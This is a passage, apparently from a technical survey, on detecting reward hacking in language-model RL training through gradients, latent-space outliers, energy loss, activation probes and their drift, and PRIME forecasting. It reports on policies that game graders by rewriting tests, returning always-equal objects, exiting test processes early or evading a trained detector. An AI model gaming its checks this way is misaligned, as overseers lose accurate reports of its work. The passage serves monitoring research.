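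The gradient of the planted word alone was more consistent. Nautiyal compared it with a target direction built from the same word in other responses, and the cosine similarity was positive on all three seeds, ranging from 0.11 to 0.30. When the target came from the word placed artificially at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. These results suggest that short cues can be detected in the gradients of individual tokens but are lost when gradients are averaged over an answer. But a team must know the cue to build the target, and could then count how often the cue appears instead.

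Trusted examples offer a way to use directions without naming a cue. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compute the gradient $\bar{g}_{\text{val}}$ that would make a policy more likely to write a set of answers that people prefer. They score each rollout by its dot product with that direction:

$$\text{score}_i = g_i \cdot \bar{g}_{\text{val}}$$

A negative score means that a small training step on the rollout would make the trusted answers less likely. Shu and colleagues drop those rollouts and give more weight to high-scoring ones. This method outperformed ordinary PPO in nearly all their comparisons on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. A team could log the share of negative scores as a warning. Style cues would still be hard to detect. A rollout that gives good advice about a bicycle chain but uses unnecessary bullets could still have a positive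 score, because most of its tokens push the policy toward better advice.

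## Distances in activation space as warning signs

Trusted answers can also serve as a reference for activations. For example, a team can measure how much the activations from a policy's answers at step 600 differ from those at step 0, without knowing the cue. By contrast, the trained probes in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) learn from labeled examples of hacking. However, activations can also differ because the answers have improved. One research group has proposed two kinds of signal that it argues respond mainly to hacking, one using the activations of a specially built reward model and the other using those of the policy.

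### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model in two parts. An *encoder* compresses each answer into a short list of numbers $s$, and a *decoder* computes the reward from that list. Training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a charge for information:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big) + \beta\sum_{y} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

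The sum covers the two answers in a pair. The encoder adds random noise to each number, and the second term measures how far the resulting distribution departs from a fixed bell curve. Training therefore pushes the encoder to discard anything that doesn't help predict the annotators' choices, which is why researchers call this design an *information bottleneck*. The best version used 128 numbers and a $\beta$ of 0.1. This $\beta$ is separate from the weight of the policy's KL penalty.

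InfoRM represents each answer as a point in a 128-dimensional *latent space*. After reinforcement learning, most of the answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked lay far from the starting model's answers. A team can check for this even if it uses a different reward model for training. Miao and colleagues also trained policies on an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only to examine the answers.

### The Cluster Separation Index

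The 2024 paper turns this pattern into a number, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

1. Pass a sample of the policy's answers through InfoRM and group the points into clusters $C_i$. The clustering method, DBSCAN, looks for dense regions and decides for itself how many there are.
2. Find the center of each cluster and its distance $d_i$ to the nearest answer from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add up the results:

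$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

If 450 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and another 50 form one at a distance of 6, the index is $90 + 300 = 390$. If all 500 answers were in the nearer cluster, the index would be 100. The index also grows with the number of answers, so a team would have to keep its sample size constant.

The index may miss outliers that are still few and scattered. Common implementations of DBSCAN give all points that fit no cluster the same label, and the published pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. If these points lie in different directions, their center could fall among the ordinary answers.

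Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of all its earlier changes. This rule suits sudden jumps. Suppose the index rises in proportion to a cue's prevalence, which goes from 1% to 50% over 23 evaluations. Under plain gradient ascent in the two-behavior model, the rule would stop training at a prevalence of about 14%. Under the natural gradient, no change would reach three times the average of the earlier ones, so the rule wouldn't stop training.

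### Allowing for the shape of the cloud

A straight-line distance ignores the fact that ordinary answers vary more in some directions than in others. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

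Here $\mu$ is the mean of the starting model's answers in the latent space, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the answers vary in each direction and how their variation in different directions is related.

Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions, and the starting model's answers center on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. We can compare two new answers:

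| Answer | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Chance of an ordinary answer being at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (3, 0) | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 32% |
| B, at (0, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 | 0.03% |

Answer B is closer to the center but far more unusual. The last column assumes that the starting model's answers follow a bell curve, so the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. In two dimensions, the chance of a distance at least this large is $e^{-D_M^2/2}$. The method counts an answer as an outlier if this chance is below 1%, and reports the share of outliers among the policy's answers as the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

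In principle, the share of outliers could give an early warning. If every hacked answer were an outlier, a shortcut in 3% of rollouts would raise the share from 1% to about 4%. The rise would be easy to see in a sample of 500 answers and would come before onset under all three definitions.

The 1% baseline depends on a good estimate of the covariance. If a team estimated it from 500 answers and applied the test directly in 128 dimensions, the test would flag more than half of the new answers from the unchanged starting model. The published method first transforms the points and drops the most extreme reference answers, which could also shift the baseline. It would be safer to measure the baseline on fresh answers from the starting model.

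### How well the outliers matched hacking

The 2024 paper tested CSI on prompts from 16 datasets, covering subjects including conversation, factual questions and safety. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of a run with an ordinary reward model and stayed high. It stayed much lower when the policy was trained with InfoRM.

Miao and colleagues report that these jumps coincided with the appearance of outliers, but the index is itself a measure of outliers. Their evidence for a link to hacking comes from GPT-4's labels for the trained policy's answers. The paper includes simulated runs with a gold reward model but doesn't plot the index against the gold score, which would have been the most direct test.

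The 2025 paper covers Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15 datasets. In all four models, answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the others. The two groups' straight-line distances overlapped heavily in the one comparison shown, for Llama2-7B on the AlpacaFarm instructions. This casts some doubt on CSI, which uses straight-line distances, although CSI applies them to clusters rather than single answers.

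With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. The policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. The paper plots both curves but doesn't measure which changed first. In a separate experiment with Llama2-7B, using the share of outliers to decide when to stop training gave a higher win rate than training to the end or using a KL penalty. The warning therefore came early enough to be useful, though stopping at a fixed step might have worked as well.

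Varying $\beta$ in InfoRM provides another check. The share of outliers rose late in training only when $\beta$ was below 0.1, and the win rate was highest at 0.1. Miao and colleagues then subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, which improved the policies further. The share of outliers stayed low in those runs, but this is weak evidence of the measure's accuracy because training penalized the distance directly.

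Both papers state that outliers indicate hacking only in InfoRM's latent space. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, answers are more spread out and outliers aren't reliable signs of hacking. A team that already has an ordinary reward model would therefore need to train an InfoRM version as well. Using InfoRM doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. Built on Llama2-7B, it was right on 73.7% of helpfulness comparisons, against 73.6% for an ordinary model, and it did better on unfamiliar test sets.

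### Would a length cue look like an outlier?

The bottleneck removes information that doesn't predict preferences, but length predicts them weakly, so whether the encoder keeps it depends on $\beta$, the penalty per nat stored. If an idealized encoder sees only which of two answers is longer, and annotators choose the longer one in a share $a$ of pairs, each nat it stores can provide at most $(2a-1)^2$ nats about their choices. With $\beta = 0.1$, storing the length is worthwhile only if this exceeds 0.1, which requires $a$ to be above about 66%. In all three preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, always choosing the longer answer was right less often than that.

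An ideal bottleneck might therefore discard length. But a real encoder's input also includes how much longer an answer is, which may predict the choice better. In tests on a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM did write much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

Discarding length makes InfoRM a better reward model but doesn't help it detect when answers are getting longer. If the encoder ignores length, a padded answer lands in the same place as a short one with the same content. If it keeps length, long answers lie further along some direction, but they count as outliers only when they go beyond the starting model's usual range. If the horizontal axis in the two-dimensional example represents length and training moves every answer to point A, every answer becomes unusually long, yet none is an outlier. The average position has moved by 1.5 standard deviations,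 so a team could detect the change by tracking the average, but better answers might also move it.

GPT-4's labels can't settle the question, because GPT-4 was prompted to look for heavy repetition, needless refusals and departures from the query. It would presumably label a long, bulleted but relevant answer about a squeaky bicycle chain as normal.

The paper that introduced energy loss provides some evidence on length from summaries of Reddit posts. Two people checked 200 cases, counting a summary as hacked if it wasn't concise, included irrelevant details or repeated the post. They agreed with InfoRM's classification 95% of the time, which suggests that excessive length can produce an outlier when the task calls for brevity. But if only 5% of the summaries were hacked, a method that called every summary normal would score just as well, so the agreement rate is hard to interpret without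 knowing the share that were hacked.

### Energy loss in the final layer

A signal from the policy itself would avoid the need for a second reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, compare the activations entering a layer with those leaving it:

$$\Delta E_\ell(x) = \|h^{\text{in}}_\ell(x)\|_1 - \|h^{\text{out}}_\ell(x)\|_1$$

The $L_1$ norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. If they are (3, −2, 1) on entering the layer and (1, −1, 1) on leaving it, the energy loss is $6 - 3 = 3$. The method averages the energy loss over every token in the answer and uses the model's final layer, where changes were most consistent across models.

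The researchers trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on general conversation and on summarizing Reddit posts. Energy loss rose gradually during training in every case, and it rose more for answers labeled as hacked than for other answers from the same trained policy. GPT-4 labeled the conversations and agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 200 cases. InfoRM labeled the summaries because GPT-4 had trouble recognizing hacking in them. The summary results therefore show that energy loss agrees with InfoRM, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent judge.

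Miao and colleagues also subtracted the change in energy loss from the reward. On AlpacaFarm instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama3-8B model's answers to those from ordinary PPO in 68% of comparisons and preferred the PPO answers in 12%; the rest were ties. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%. Limiting energy loss evidently helped, but a policy trained this way might learn shortcuts that don't raise it, which would make energy loss less useful as a warning sign.

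### Energy loss and dependence on the prompt

The proposed explanation is that a hacking policy pays less attention to the prompt and falls back on patterns that the reward model likes. Miao and colleagues derive an upper limit on the *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$, a measure of how much the prompt tells us about the answer:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell(X) + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

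They argue that rising energy loss lowers this limit as long as the loss stays below $-\alpha_\ell$. But they define $\alpha_\ell$ as minus the average energy loss, so the expectation is the variance of the energy loss. If the energy loss rose by the same amount for every prompt, the limit wouldn't change.

A second theorem instead uses the size of the final layer's output to set an upper limit on the mutual information. This limit falls when the output shrinks, and that shrinkage accounts for most of the rise in energy loss. But the mutual information doesn't necessarily fall with its upper limit. Both proofs also have a faulty step, which requires a probability density to be at most 1 even though it was defined as infinitely high at a single point.

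The experiments support the explanation better than the theorems do. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Miao and colleagues measured how much each answer's perplexity fell when the model could see the prompt:

$$\text{dependence} = \frac{\text{PPL}(y) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

An answer with a perplexity of 20 without the prompt and 5 with it would score 0.75. In the three models tested, answers with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts. Length might explain part of this pattern, because the later sentences of a long answer are often predictable from the earlier ones, with or without the prompt.

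For a style cue, the effect could be very small. A stock line of self-praise may not depend on the prompt, but it is too short to change the average over a whole answer much.

### Choosing a threshold

Energy loss also rises for answers labeled as normal, so an increase alone isn't enough to raise an alarm. The paper calls the rise that accompanies hacking "excessive" but gives no threshold that a team could use on a new run. The size of activations differs between models, so a threshold from Llama3-8B probably wouldn't work for Mistral-7B. A team could set a threshold using earlier runs of the same model that had no known hacking, but it would also need to know how much energy loss rises when the policy improves without hacking.

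The table compares the practical requirements of the three measures.

| | Cluster Separation Index | Mahalanobis outlier share | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplies the activations | InfoRM | InfoRM | The policy |
| Preference data | Required | Required | Not required |
| Reference | Starting model's answers | Starting model's answers | Starting model's energy loss on the same prompts |
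| Work at each check | Run InfoRM on the answers and cluster them | Run InfoRM on the answers and compute distances | Add up activations the policy already computes |

Computing a Mahalanobis distance in 128 dimensions takes roughly 16,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to running a reward model with 7 billion parameters. If InfoRM already supplies the reward, that model is running anyway, and monitoring adds only the distance calculation. If the reward comes from an AI judge or a test suite, the team would have to collect preference data and train InfoRM just for monitoring. Energy loss works with any kind of reward and adds almost no computation at each step, which is why Wang, Tian and colleagues recommend it for continuous monitoring in their survey of reward hacking.

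### Coincidence and lead time

None of the three papers measures lead time. They show that hacked answers differ from normal ones, and that the averages change during runs in which quality later declines. The monitoring in the 2024 paper has "some latency" and requires running the model on test prompts.

A proper test would compare each alarm with a known onset, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did for agents that read training logs. Their CHERRL runs would suit energy loss especially well, since a team could record energy loss at every step. To use the outlier measures, the team would first have to train an InfoRM model on suitable preferences, and it's unclear whether a warm closing line would be unusual in that model's latent space.

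Independent evidence is also lacking. All three papers have the same lead researcher and several co-authors in common, and no other group appears to have replicated the detection results. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues call energy loss a reliable signal, but they base this on the original paper.

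## Trained probes and how they drift

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns from labeled examples which activations accompany hacking and which accompany honest work. It can be more specific than a distance measure, which grows for anything unusual. But someone has to label the examples, and the policy keeps changing after the probe is trained.

### From labeled activations to an alarm

Making a probe takes four steps:

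1. Collect answers with and without the shortcut, and label them.
2. Run the model over each answer and store its activations at one or more layers. Each token has its own vector, so combine them into a single vector $h$, for example by averaging.
3. Fit a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression. It learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that give hacking answers high scores:

$$s(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

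4. Choose the score that will trigger an alarm, using labeled answers that the classifier hasn't seen.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, set the threshold so that 5% of honest validation answers triggered it. At that rate most flagged answers would be honest while a shortcut is rare, but the flagged share of a whole batch can still be informative. If the probe flags a fraction $f$ of honest answers and a fraction $c$ of hacking ones, and the shortcut's prevalence is $p$, the flagged share is

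$$f + p\,(c - f)$$

If $f$ is 5% and $c$ is 68%, a shortcut that appears in 5% of rollouts raises the flagged share from 5% to about 8.2%. The sampling error for 512 rollouts is about one percentage point, so the rise would be visible well before onset under all three definitions.

However, both rates can change during a run. In one of Wong and colleagues' tests, a policy rewarded for writing biographies with many facts learned to invent them. The probe caught 68% of the hacking in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacking that emerged during reinforcement learning. At a 30% detection rate, the same shortcut would raise the flagged share to only 6.3%. A change in $f$ would be worse, because if the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 8%, the batch would look almost exactly as if 5% of rollouts had started hacking.

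### Attempts and successes

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels make. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of labeling 173,561 of Qwen3-8B's attempts at programming problems. One marked any attempted shortcut, such as editing the tests, and the other marked only shortcuts that worked, meaning the code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

On problems where the model could edit the tests, three activation-based detectors trained to flag only successful shortcuts ranked an attempted shortcut above an honest answer just 13% to 65% of the time. When trained to flag every attempt, the same detectors did so 96% to 99.8% of the time. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the training data had succeeded, so labeling only the successes as shortcuts trained the detectors to treat most tampering as honest.

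This matters for early warning because a policy's first attempts to game the reward may fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on coding problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. In the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, mostly with checks that their own solutions failed. They went back to solving problems honestly, but from about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that always passed. A probe trained on successful rewrites might have missed the first phase.

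The best detector that Jiang and colleagues built from generation-time activations alone averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring tokens. This should help it detect a short cue, such as a line of self-praise, which would have little effect on an average over the whole answer. But a longer answer has more tokens to choose the top eight from, so their average could rise with length alone.

The detector ranked shortcuts correctly 98.7% of the time. A simple classifier that used 22 features of the finished files and no activations reached 98.5%, and combining several detectors of both kinds reached 99.7%. When a shortcut is visible in the text, as bullets and stock phrases are, a probe may add little to a well-chosen count of those features.

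### The sparse-autoencoder monitor

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* labels answers by the model that wrote them. The method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses an activation vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune two adapters for the same model, one on ordinary instructions and one on *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of answers that exploit weaknesses in how they are graded.
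2. Record the activations of both at every token in the last four layers, and train a sparse autoencoder with about 8,000 features for each layer.
3. Compress the features, and train a linear classifier for each layer to tell which adapter produced a token.
4. Average the classifiers' probabilities over the tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

The researchers then applied the monitor to adapters that were not used to train it, whose fine-tuning data mixed the two kinds of example. The table gives F1 scores, using GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as ground truth.

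| Hacking examples in the data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor's average score also rose with the share of hacking examples, though less clearly for Qwen, so the classifiers generalized to the mixtures. The F1 scores are harder to interpret. An adapter that never hacks produces no hacking to detect, so the perfect score in the first row suggests that the measure also counts honest answers. If so, the scores for the 5% adapters could mostly reflect agreement about honest answers.

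The labels are also a problem because every token from the hacking adapter counts as hacking, even in an honest answer. The classifiers could therefore learn any difference between the two adapters, including style. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using attempts from a single model and labeling the behavior in each one.

These adapters also differ from a policy partway through training. The main text describes fine-tuning on examples of hacking, although an appendix names GRPO as the algorithm. Either way, the 5% adapter is a finished model that learned from hacking examples the researchers supplied, while a policy at 5% prevalence has only begun to exploit a cue it found on its own. The paper's "early" detection means early within an answer. The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. The experiment doesn't measure how many training steps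 of warning a team would get.

### How a fixed boundary fails

*Probe drift* is a change in a probe's readings or accuracy caused by a change in the policy's internal representation. Suppose a probe reads only two numbers from the assistant's activations. Honest answers cluster around (0, 0) and self-praising answers around (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The probe flags an answer when the first number exceeds 1. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a self-praising answer above an honest one.

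| What training did to the representation | Honest center | Self-praise center | Honest answers flagged | Self-praise flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.3% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Moved everything left by 1.5 | (−1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | Almost none | 16% | 99.8% |
| Moved everything right by 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | (3.5, 0) | 84% | Almost all | 99.8% |
| Rotated it by 90 degrees | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |

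The two kinds of answer stay equally far apart in every row, and a new boundary would separate them as well as the old one did. With the old boundary, the alarm stops firing after a shift to the left and fires almost constantly after a shift to the right. The AUC doesn't change in either case, because it depends only on the order of the scores. After the rotation, the probe reads the wrong number and does no better than chance.

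### How far probes drift

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes reading details such as a character's name or location fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, with all three random seeds. The networks appear to have been small, with eight layers, and trained on synthetic stories.

The information was still there. Dingeto recovered it by running the same texts $x$ through the old and new versions of a network and fitting an *affine map*, which combines a matrix $A$ with a shift $c$:

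$$\min_{A,\,c}\; \sum_x \big\| A\,h_{\text{new}}(x) + c - h_{\text{old}}(x) \big\|^2$$

The old probe then takes $A\,h_{\text{new}} + c$ as input instead of $h_{\text{new}}$. Fitting the map took about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels. The map restored the probes in all nine cases. Three of these involved further training, and six involved moving a probe between networks with different seeds. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the drift had also stretched or squeezed the representation.

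Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found milder drift in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning with adapters. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the probe tests, depending on the kind of adapter, and about 14% of the tests ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Probes for private information degraded most, and probes for refusals were the most stable, even though one of the adapters had trained the model's refusals directly. These figures probably understate the problem for a live alarm, because shifting all of a probe's scores equally leaves its AUC unchanged.

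In a follow-up test, affine realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC, but the probes for private information returned almost exactly to their original accuracy.

A team that realigns its probe during a run has to compare the two checkpoints on the same texts. If it instead matched the average activation of current rollouts to the average from step 0, it could remove the signal it was looking for. In the two-dimensional example, self-praise spreading from 5% to 90% of answers would move the current average by $0.85 \times 2 = 1.7$ toward the self-praise cluster. The correction would subtract this movement and hide the shortcut.

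Another way to avoid drift is to run the current rollouts through a frozen copy of the starting model and apply the probe to that copy's activations. Wong and colleagues note that many earlier studies that used probes in reinforcement learning did this. A run with a KL penalty already passes every rollout through a frozen reference copy, so this could add little compute. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, so the probe would miss anything present in the policy's own activations but not in its answers. This isn't a problem for cues such as bullets or self-praise, which appear in the text.

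### Why some probes last

Some probes stay accurate through much longer training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo3-7B to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. Their best probe is a small transformer that reads the activations of every layer. When trained at step 200,000, it had an AUC of 0.76 at that checkpoint and 0.75 at the last one, more than a million steps later. On another model, Apertus-8B, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell only from 0.78 to 0.74.

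Model size doesn't explain the contrast with Duan, whose larger model also had 7 billion parameters. The type of probe evidently matters. On the same OLMo checkpoints, a probe that adapted the model's own weights fell from 0.67 to 0.57. A linear probe was weak even on the checkpoint it was trained on, with an AUC of 0.58 at step 800,000. The stage of training may matter too, because a network could have settled into a stable representation after 200,000 steps, while fine-tuning gives it new material.

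Whether a probe drifts may depend most on what it predicts. A hard mathematics question is hard for nearly every checkpoint, so a probe that had learned to recognize hard questions would keep ranking them correctly however the model changed. Consistent with this, when Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to a checkpoint's weights, its true average score dropped from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's prediction dropped only from 0.52 to 0.46, and the AUC hardly changed. A shortcut changes the policy's behavior while the questions stay the same, so a probe that relies on question difficulty may miss it.

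Evidence from reinforcement learning is more encouraging, but limited. Jiang and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty from a text-only detector, and by step 240 the policy had learned to evade the detector. An activation probe not used in the training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. That figure doesn't include false alarms, so we can't rule out a shift that made the probe flag more of everything.

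Wu and Tang compared internal directions before and after 200 steps of GRPO. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one concept, such as exploiting a metric instead of doing the job it measures. The average difference in activations within the pairs gives a *concept direction*, also called a *persona vector* when the concept is a character trait. Directions from the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, so they had hardly rotated. But subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels any shift that affects both equally. In the two shifted rows of the table above, the similarity would be exactly 1 even though the alarm had failed.

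### Drift as a signal

If a shortcut changes the policy's activations, the movement itself might serve as a warning. A change in a probe's average score has two parts. Let $s_k(Y)$ be the average score when checkpoint $k$ reads a set of answers $Y$, and let $Y_0$ and $Y_t$ be the rollouts at steps 0 and $t$. Then

$$s_t(Y_t) - s_0(Y_0) = \big[s_0(Y_t) - s_0(Y_0)\big] + \big[s_t(Y_t) - s_0(Y_t)\big]$$

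The first bracket measures how the text has changed, using the starting model's activations. The second measures how activations on the same text differ between two checkpoints. Wong and colleagues call the second *representation drift* and use it to study policies that train against a probe. The split resembles the Price equation, whose second term is zero for traits that we can read off the text but may not be zero for a probe on the policy's own activations. If self-praise is spreading, the first bracket should rise, but the second could rise just because the probe no longer measures self-praise accurately.

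General movement of the policy is weaker evidence than movement toward a particular cue. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured general movement in the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. For each weight matrix, it found the dominant direction of the total change since the start of training. Between steps 20 and 80, this direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 less in a run where the model exploited leaked answers.

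This result is preliminary, and the comparison comes too late to serve as a warning, because the hacking run's proxy reward was already close to its ceiling by about step 50. The result also doesn't show that the change in direction was specific to hacking, because a policy that mastered a new, legitimate technique at step 50 might change direction just as much.

Wu and Tang projected each rollout's activations onto the "shortcut" direction throughout training, both in a run where the model could overwrite the tests and in a matched run where it couldn't. The average projection rose along with the hacking rate in the first run and stayed flat in the second. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the hacking less closely. Wu and Tang don't report that the projection rose before the hacking did, so tracking it may not detect hacking any earlier than counting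 rewritten tests would.

The essential control is a matched run with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, but with a reward that lacks the cue. Any movement that appears in both runs comes from ordinary learning. CHERRL could supply such a run, but a team can't create one if it doesn't know what flaw to remove from its reward.

Unrelated directions offer a partial substitute within a single run. If the average activation moves by a vector $\Delta$ in $d$ dimensions, it typically moves about $\|\Delta\|/\sqrt{d}$ along a random direction. With 4,096 dimensions that is $\|\Delta\|/64$, so a movement of $0.1\,\|\Delta\|$ toward the cue would be about six times the typical amount. This test is probably too easy to pass, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and meaningful concepts tend to lie along the more variable ones. Directions for other concepts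 are a fairer comparison. Wu and Tang compared their shortcut direction with control directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The shortcut direction ranked a hacking rollout above a non-hacking one 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for the controls.

A direction built to detect metric exploitation may not respond to a style cue. In Wu and Tang's sentence pairs, a speaker openly reasons about raising a score without doing the work. An assistant that has drifted into answering every question about a bicycle chain with bullet points may not represent its answers as exploiting a metric. A team could instead build a direction for bullet points from pairs of answers with and without them, but it would first have to suspect that bullet points were the cue. PRIME, which forecasts shortcuts from frozen concept vectors, also requires a list of concepts in advance.

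## Forecasting a shortcut before it is common

A probe can detect reward hacking only once some rollouts contain it. Researchers have also tried to predict a shortcut earlier, when almost no rollouts contain it or before training starts. One method questions the policy about weaknesses in its reward, another estimates the probability of exploits too rare to sample, and a third simulates the training run. All three were tested on programming tasks.

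### Asking the policy about loopholes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, argue that a policy learns to understand its scorer's weaknesses before it exploits them often. They call this ability PRIME, from the initials of their title, and divide it into three parts:

- *Correctness self-assessment* means judging whether a program does its task.
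- *Proxy recognition* means predicting whether the tests will accept it.
- *Exploit reasoning* means explaining how a program could pass the tests without doing the task.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition problems, using an incomplete test suite as the reward. A program could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the test process early, or by adding a file that changes how the tests run. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete suite but less than 10% of a complete one.

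To measure PRIME at a checkpoint, the researchers did the following:

1. Take a fixed set of hacked solutions.
2. Show the policy each solution and its task, and ask three separate questions. Does the program solve the task? Would a limited test suite accept it? Is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task?
3. Have two other language models grade each written answer from 0 to 5.
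4. Report the share of solutions for which all three answers earn at least a 4. This is the joint PRIME score.

The solutions never change, so a rising score must come from the policy. The table shows when each measurement crossed its threshold.

| Measurement | Threshold | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 0.25 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 0.25 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 0.25 | 103 |
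| Joint PRIME score | 0.35 | 124 |
| Hack rate | 25% at two successive evaluations | 164 |

The joint score led sustained hacking by about 40 steps. Since both quantities rise during training, this lead could be a coincidence. Beigi and colleagues therefore compared 200 checkpoints from before onset that had similar hack rates but different PRIME scores. Among those hacking in less than 5% of rollouts, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but had a low score reached only 25%. The score evidently added information beyond the current hack rate.

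### What a high PRIME score means

Self-assessment crosses its threshold first, but its crossing is the least informative. The grading rubric gives a 4 or 5 for a clear verdict on a program, even if the verdict is wrong. At step 40, after self-assessment had crossed its threshold, the policy's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacked solutions as correct. That share fell to 14% by step 200. Any training on code might teach a model to give clearer verdicts, so the 137 steps between the self-assessment crossing and hacking shouldn't count as warning time.

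The 40-step lead also has weaknesses. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. Nearby values give the same order, but nobody fixed a threshold in advance and applied it to new runs. The lead also comes from curves averaged over runs, which don't show how often the score would have given a warning in individual runs.

The researchers knew all three exploits beforehand and used examples of them in the questions. A team with such a list could repair the tests. To forecast an unknown exploit, the score would have to rise when the policy discusses loopholes other than the one it is about to use. One experiment suggests the ability is fairly specific. When the researchers blocked two of the three exploits partway through training, the policy switched to the third, and its reasoning about that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

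A high score can also persist after the reward is fixed. When the researchers replaced the faulty reward with the complete tests at step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. The policy had retained the ability to hack, and when the researchers restored the faulty reward, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The score therefore measures how quickly a policy could start hacking if the reward allowed it, and an alarm based on it would keep flagging a run that had been repaired. These branches all started from a policy that already hacked, so they don't show how often the score rises when the tests are sound from the start.

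Signals from activations came slightly earlier, at steps 22, 43 and 96. But Beigi and colleagues computed the three concept directions from the step-200 checkpoint, when high-scoring answers were plentiful, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints, so a team at step 22 wouldn't have had them. The readings may also have risen partly because of probe drift, as the network came to resemble the step-200 checkpoint. A fairer test would take directions from one finished run and use them in the next.

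### Estimating the rate of an unseen exploit

If a policy writes an exploit once in 20,000 rollouts, an ordinary sample will probably contain none. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to measure such rates in 2026 with *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a source where the event is common and then corrects for how unusual they are. The samples are openings of a chain of thought. With $z_i$ for the $i$th opening, the estimate is

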